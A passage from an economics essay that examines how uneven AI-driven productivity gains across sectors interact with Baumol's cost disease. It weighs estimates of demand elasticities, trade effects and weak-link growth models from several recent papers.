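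Two versions of one conference abstract describe the same model and give the same range for TFP growth, 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points a year, but their conclusions differ in tone. The version that himaginary reproduced in December 2025 concluded that uneven gains "could diminish aggregate productivity gains", especially with inelastic demand and limited movement of factors. The version in the American Economic Association's programme for January 2026 calls the effect "quantitatively small" unless both conditions are present.

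The two conclusions are compatible, but the authors changed which case they present as the normal one. Neither abstract contains new evidence on σ or on how easily people change sectors. The published version of May 2026 keeps the more reassuring wording.

Both conference abstracts also give a range for individual sectors, from 0.1 percentage points in farming, fishing and mining to 3 points in knowledge-intensive services. The abstracts describe these gains as cumulative, but the figures must be annual, because the whole economy could not gain 0.9 per cent a year if no sector gained more than 3 per cent in ten years.

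Over a decade, the two rates compound to about 1 and 34 per cent, a wider gap than in the example for scenario 3. In an extreme case, the knowledge-intensive quarter of the economy gains 34 per cent and everything else gains 1. Total TFP then rises by 8.5 per cent at σ = 1. At σ = 0.1 it rises by 7.8 per cent if factors can move and by 4.0 per cent if they cannot. So even at the limits of the paper's range, more than nine-tenths of the gain remains when factors move freely. If they could not move, inelastic demand would remove more than half of the gain, and the loss could no longer fairly be called "quantitatively small".

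### What trade does to the effect

The trade paper does not report the Baumol effect separately. Filippucci and colleagues say their model allows for it, but they expect it to be smaller than in a closed economy. A country can export part of the extra output from its banks and software firms and import goods that AI has improved less, so it needs a smaller shift of workers or a smaller fall in prices.

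Their method of solving the model captures changes in sector shares. They divide each productivity gain into small steps, calculate the effect of one step with the current shares, update prices and spending, and then take the next step. A sector that loses share during the decade therefore counts for less in the later steps. The published totals already include any resulting loss, mixed with the effects of changing import and export prices.

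Several assumptions determine how large that hidden loss can be:

- Workers can move between sectors within a country, but capital cannot. Filippucci and colleagues describe this as a middle case between the two extremes of the 2024 paper.
- Inputs from different sectors are complements, with an elasticity below 1. A car maker cannot easily replace steel with plastics. This leaves room for a Baumol effect in what firms buy from one another.
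- Households choose between sectors with an elasticity σ. Only in the special case of σ = 1 does their spending rule out a Baumol effect on the demand side.
- Products of the same sector from different countries are substitutes, with an elasticity above 1, so a country that becomes cheaper can win customers from its competitors.

The treatment of adoption also makes a large Baumol effect less likely than in scenario 3. AI adoption is already as high as 25 per cent among firms in computing and professional services, compared with less than 5 per cent in manufacturing. Filippucci and colleagues assume that adoption rises by the same number of percentage points in every sector of a country, so these gaps stay constant. Because the trade paper counts only gains from the rise in adoption after 2024, sectoral gains within a country differ only because exposure does.

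In the central scenario, with medium adoption and expanded exposure, real income per person grows by an extra 0.1 to 0.95 percentage points a year, depending on the OECD country. Mexico and Colombia are near the bottom in every scenario, while Luxembourg, Switzerland and the United States are near the top. Cheaper imports account for up to half of the gain in the Latin American and central and eastern European members. For a country that adopted no AI, lost export revenue would offset part of this benefit and leave only a moderate gain.

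Trading partners may also help each other adopt the technology. In separate simulations with strong learning from suppliers abroad, the productivity gains of some Latin American countries triple, and those of several central and eastern European countries rise by 30 to 40 per cent. The extra adoption could weaken the Baumol effect if it reaches farms and factories, or strengthen it if it mainly reaches the services that are already ahead.

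However, trade can ease the effect only for individual countries. The world is a closed economy, so the loss to world output still depends on how readily buyers switch between sectors and how easily labour and capital can follow them.

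## How large the effect is likely to be

Past productivity booms give some evidence of how readily buyers switch between sectors when relative prices change. In their slides, Filippucci and colleagues cite the American computer boom, when TFP in the manufacture of computers, electronics and optical products rose by around 800 per cent between 1995 and 2007. The industry's share of value added fell from 2.2 to 1.7 per cent over the same period, as expected from Baumol's argument.

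The industry's falling share reduced aggregate growth only slightly. With a constant share of 2.2 per cent, the industry would have added about 0.40 percentage points a year to aggregate TFP growth. If its share fell steadily to 1.7 per cent, it added about 0.36 points, roughly a ninth less.

The same figures imply that buyers responded strongly to the fall in price. The ratio of the industry's share to that of all other industries fell by 23 per cent while its relative productivity rose about ninefold. The formula for mobile workers, 9^(σ−1) = 0.77, gives a σ of about 0.88, and the formula for immobile workers gives almost the same value. Some of the fall in share probably came from production moving abroad, which would mean σ was higher.

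But computer manufacturing is a weak guide to AI in services. Manufacturers could put cheap processors into cars, phones and shop tills, but few firms need a second audit. The 800 per cent figure also depends on adjustments for quality. Statisticians count a faster computer as more output, but have no comparable way to measure improvements in legal advice. The computer industry was also tiny, whereas knowledge-intensive services make up a quarter of the economy. If their share shrank in the same proportion, it would fall to about 20 per cent, and far more workers and capital would have to move.

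### Seventy years of American data

Nordhaus found that between 1948 and 2001, prices in slow-growing industries rose and their real output fell relative to other industries. The fall in relative output is evidence against a σ of zero, because if buyers had insisted on fixed proportions, the two kinds of output would have grown together. His estimates of the growth disease range from 0.27 to 0.89 percentage points a year, depending on the method.

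Duernecker, Herrendorf and Valentinyi (2022), in *Structural Change within the Services Sector and the Future of Cost Disease*, arrive at a lower figure than Nordhaus. They calculated that American TFP would have grown by 0.81 per cent a year from 1949 to 2019 if each of 63 industries had kept its weight of around 1950. It actually grew by 0.57 per cent a year, so the growth disease lowered annual growth by 0.24 percentage points. Part of the difference arises because Nordhaus compared growth under the first year's mix of industries with growth under the last year's mix, while Duernecker and colleagues compared growth under the first mix with growth under each year's actual mix.

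A loss of 0.24 points out of 0.81 is large, but it built up over seventy years as the 1950 weights became less accurate. A ten-year projection is more like the first decade in the data, when those weights were still recent and the loss was 0.09 points a year out of 1.08, or about a twelfth. The loss peaked at 0.48 points in the 1980s and had fallen to 0.13 by the 2010s.

Duernecker and colleagues expect little further slowdown. If each sector keeps improving at its average rate for 1999 to 2019, labour productivity growth falls from 0.81 per cent a year in 2019–2039 to 0.74 per cent in 2069–2089. If services with slow productivity growth stop improving altogether, it falls from 0.73 to 0.65 per cent. Most of the past drag came from the shift out of goods production, which has already shrunk from 45 to 20 per cent of the economy, so there is much less room for further decline. Şen (2020),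 in *Structural Change within the Services Sector, Baumol's Cost Disease*, likewise finds that the disease matters less as economies develop. But the American simulation extends past trends and does not include a sudden burst of productivity in one part of the service sector.

### How low the elasticity could be

Duernecker and colleagues based their forecast on two elasticities estimated from American data for 1947 to 2019. σ is 0.27 between goods and services, so buyers hardly switch between them when relative prices change. It is 1.03 between services with fast and slow productivity growth, close to 1, the value at which spending shares stay constant. Household survey data for 1999 to 2015 support the same pattern, with σ below 1 between goods and services and above 1 within services.

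AI raises productivity mainly in services, so both elasticities matter. The one within services covers care and hospitality, which AI helps little and which compete with other services for spending. The one between services and goods covers building and farming, which count as goods. The table applies the estimates to two examples from the previous section. In these examples, knowledge-intensive services make up 25 per cent of the economy, other services 55 per cent and goods 20 per cent, and no labour or capital moves between sectors. The column of estimated elasticities uses 1.03 within services and 0.27 between services and goods.

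| TFP gain in knowledge-intensive services and elsewhere | σ = 1 throughout | Estimated elasticities | σ = 0.27 throughout | σ = 0.1 throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16.8% and 3.6% | 6.8% | 6.7% | 6.4% | 5.7% |
| 34% and 1% | 8.5% | 8.3% | 6.5% | 4.0% |

With the estimated elasticities, the Baumol effect almost disappears even though nobody changes sector. The loss is 0.03 percentage points over ten years in the first example and 0.2 points in the second.

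The estimate of 1.03 may be too favourable for AI, because its two groups of services do not correspond to the sectors AI helps and the sectors it doesn't. Duernecker and colleagues sorted industries by past productivity growth, which put legal services and computer systems design in the slow group alongside hospitals, so their estimate does not measure how readily buyers switch between legal work and care. It also describes trends over seventy years, and buyers may respond less over ten years.

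The fourth column allows for this by assuming that buyers switch between any two sectors as reluctantly as they do between goods and services. The loss is then about a twentieth of the gain in the first example and almost a quarter in the second. These estimates don't support a σ of 0.1 between all sectors, although it might suit a single product such as the annual audit. Combining such a low σ with a complete ban on movement for ten years is a stress test, and a forecast should give it little weight.

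### Richer households and growing sectors

In Filippucci and colleagues' demand formula, spending shares respond only to prices. As households grow richer, they may spend a larger part of their income on care, schooling and restaurants regardless of prices, and slow sectors would then make up a larger share of the economy even at σ = 1.

Duernecker and colleagues find that households do shift their spending towards slow services as they get richer. In the household survey, when total spending is 10 per cent higher, spending on slow services is 11 to 12 per cent higher and spending on fast ones is a little over 10 per cent higher. But the shift is gradual. In their model, the ratio of slow to fast service spending rises with total consumption to the power of 0.101. If AI made households 10 per cent richer over a decade, the ratio would rise by 1 per cent, taking slow services from 60 to 60.2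 per cent of service spending. Higher incomes also move spending from goods to services in general, which benefits law and finance as well as care.

Another objection concerns the productivity gains themselves, which Filippucci and colleagues calculate before they run the model. A sector's productivity may depend on how fast it grows, because expanding firms buy newer equipment and learn from experience. Economists call this the Kaldor–Verdoorn law, and in its simplest form it is

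q = β₀ + β₁y

where q is a sector's productivity growth and y its output growth. A positive β₁ means that faster growth in output makes the sector more productive. Rial and Fernández (2023), in *Does tertiarisation slow down productivity growth?*, estimated a fuller version for groups of industries and added it to Baumol's mechanism. In most of the ten rich economies they studied over 1978 to 2007, the shift to services gradually lowered productivity growth.

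The law could either raise or lower the total when applied to AI. In the earlier example of legal services and care, legal output grew by 40 per cent even though 30 per cent of the lawyers left, so a positive β₁ would make the remaining lawyers more productive still. This would add to growth, but if care has fewer economies of scale, it would also widen the productivity gap between the two sectors and so enlarge the Baumol effect. The relationship may be weaker for AI than it was for factories, because AI companies develop models for customers in every sector, and a law firm can buy a better model regardless of how fast the legal sector is growing.

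### Substitutes and robots

Innovation can also change σ. Coey (2025) argues that when one sector's output becomes very cheap, inventors have a strong incentive to turn it into a substitute for what the slow sectors sell. His example is the string quartet, which economists often use to illustrate the cost disease. Four musicians need as long to play a piece as they ever did, but most people now listen to recordings. Baumol acknowledged in 1967 that the mass media had created close substitutes for live performance.

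This is a good reason not to project a low σ many decades ahead, but it is weaker over ten years, because someone has to invent the substitute and buyers have to accept it. Software cannot lift a patient or pour concrete. Coey also allows that some people will pay for a human because they are human, and for them no machine can be a perfect substitute.

Coey also argues that low measured growth can hide a large rise in living standards. If code becomes almost free, it makes up almost none of GDP, so further progress in coding barely raises measured growth, even though people have all the code they want. On its own, this argument doesn't remove the Baumol effect from Filippucci and colleagues' results. In a model like theirs, where households divide their spending the same way at every income, total output measures how well off people are. An 8 per cent rise in output then makes buyers only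 8 per cent better off, however much legal work they receive. Coey concedes this in a footnote but adds that real GDP can still miss better quality and new products.

AI-driven robots would weaken the Baumol effect more directly, by raising productivity in manual work. This is plausible given that labour productivity in goods production grew by 2.05 per cent a year between 1947 and 2019, compared with 1.24 per cent in services, according to Duernecker and colleagues. But farms and factories achieved this growth with machines that do repetitive work in controlled settings, and frail people are rarely cared for in such settings. Productivity in hospitals and nursing homes grew by 0.11 per cent a year.

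Çakır Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, report that American labour productivity has risen well above its pre-pandemic trend since late 2022, and that a few industries account for most of the improvement. Industries that use more AI have tended to improve faster, but AI adoption explains little of the change in which industries drive aggregate growth. The gains are therefore as uneven as Filippucci and colleagues assume, but they are not yet clear evidence of AI's effect.

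### Why the Penn Wharton estimate has the opposite sign

In the Penn Wharton Budget Model, shifts between sectors raise growth by a lasting 0.04 percentage points a year because the sectors most exposed to AI already had faster TFP growth for other reasons. This raises aggregate growth only if those sectors gain weight in the economy during the AI transition. In Filippucci and colleagues' model, they lose weight whenever σ is below 1.

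The two estimates also measure different things. Filippucci and colleagues count only the gains from AI over ten years. The Penn Wharton figure comes from growth that would have taken place without AI and continues after adoption has levelled off. From 2035 to 2075, it compounds to 1.6 per cent of GDP, which is most of the projected increase over that period from 1.5 to 3.7 per cent above the path without AI.

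The comparison brings out something that AI gains alone leave out. Relative prices depend on all of a sector's productivity growth, whatever its cause. With σ below 1, the loss grows with the variance of that total:

variance of total growth = variance of trend growth + variance of AI gains + 2 × covariance of the two

If AI mainly helps sectors that were slow, the covariance is negative and AI could make growth more even across sectors. Labour productivity in legal services grew by only 0.37 per cent a year in Duernecker and colleagues' data. An extra 1.5 percentage points from AI would raise that rate to 1.87 per cent, close to the rate in goods production. Computer systems design and much of banking were also slow, at about 0.8 per cent. Publishing, which includes software, and securities trading were already fast, at 2.9 and 2.7 per cent, and AI would increase their lead. The record is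 too mixed to show that AI will reduce the Baumol effect, but projections that start every sector from the same trend may overstate it.

### Weak links and explosive growth

Much of the wider debate is about tasks within production, where the same logic applies. Filippucci and colleagues quote a remark by Aghion, Jones and Jones about what is essential but hard to improve. Aghion, Jones and Jones also showed that growth could become explosive if AI completely automated the production of both goods and ideas. As long as people still have to do some essential tasks, those tasks limit output.

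Jones and Tonetti (2026) quantify this argument in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* They call the hard-to-improve tasks "weak links" and assume that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1. In their simulation, automation speeds up research, which produces better machines and further automation. Yet output is only 4 per cent above a constant-growth path by 2040 and 19 per cent above by 2060.

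These figures are not directly comparable with Filippucci and colleagues' projections. An extra 0.9 percentage points of growth a year would raise output by 9 per cent in ten years, but Jones and Tonetti's constant-growth path already includes automation at its historical pace. They also call their results very preliminary, because they estimated the share of automated tasks by asking ChatGPT.

Their history suggests that economies have escaped weak links by moving more tasks to machines. If American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, almost none of the TFP growth up to 2023 would have happened, even with machines still improving at the tasks they already did. This supports Filippucci and colleagues' emphasis on the breadth of AI's gains.

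Some other projections show far faster growth. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists a scenario by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which full automation within twenty years raises growth to about 18 per cent a year. With its standard settings, a model from the research group Epoch AI produces annual growth of 30 per cent by 2035, although its lead author, Ege Erdil, does not expect American growth to average that much over the next ten years.

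Korinek and Suh disagree with Jones and Tonetti about how soon machines can do the last essential tasks. Both pairs assume an elasticity between tasks (σ) below 1, so σ does not explain the gap between their forecasts. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, growth eventually becomes infinite if machines take over every task, but falls back to the slow rate at which people improve if a small set of tasks always needs human labour. Output per person is very similar in both cases for the first 75 years.

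Research may shorten that period. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Davidson and colleagues in which advances in one field of research help others, and growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks if automation spreads fast enough. Filippucci and colleagues omit this channel from their projections, although they note in their slides that sustained long-run growth depends on whether AI boosts innovation.
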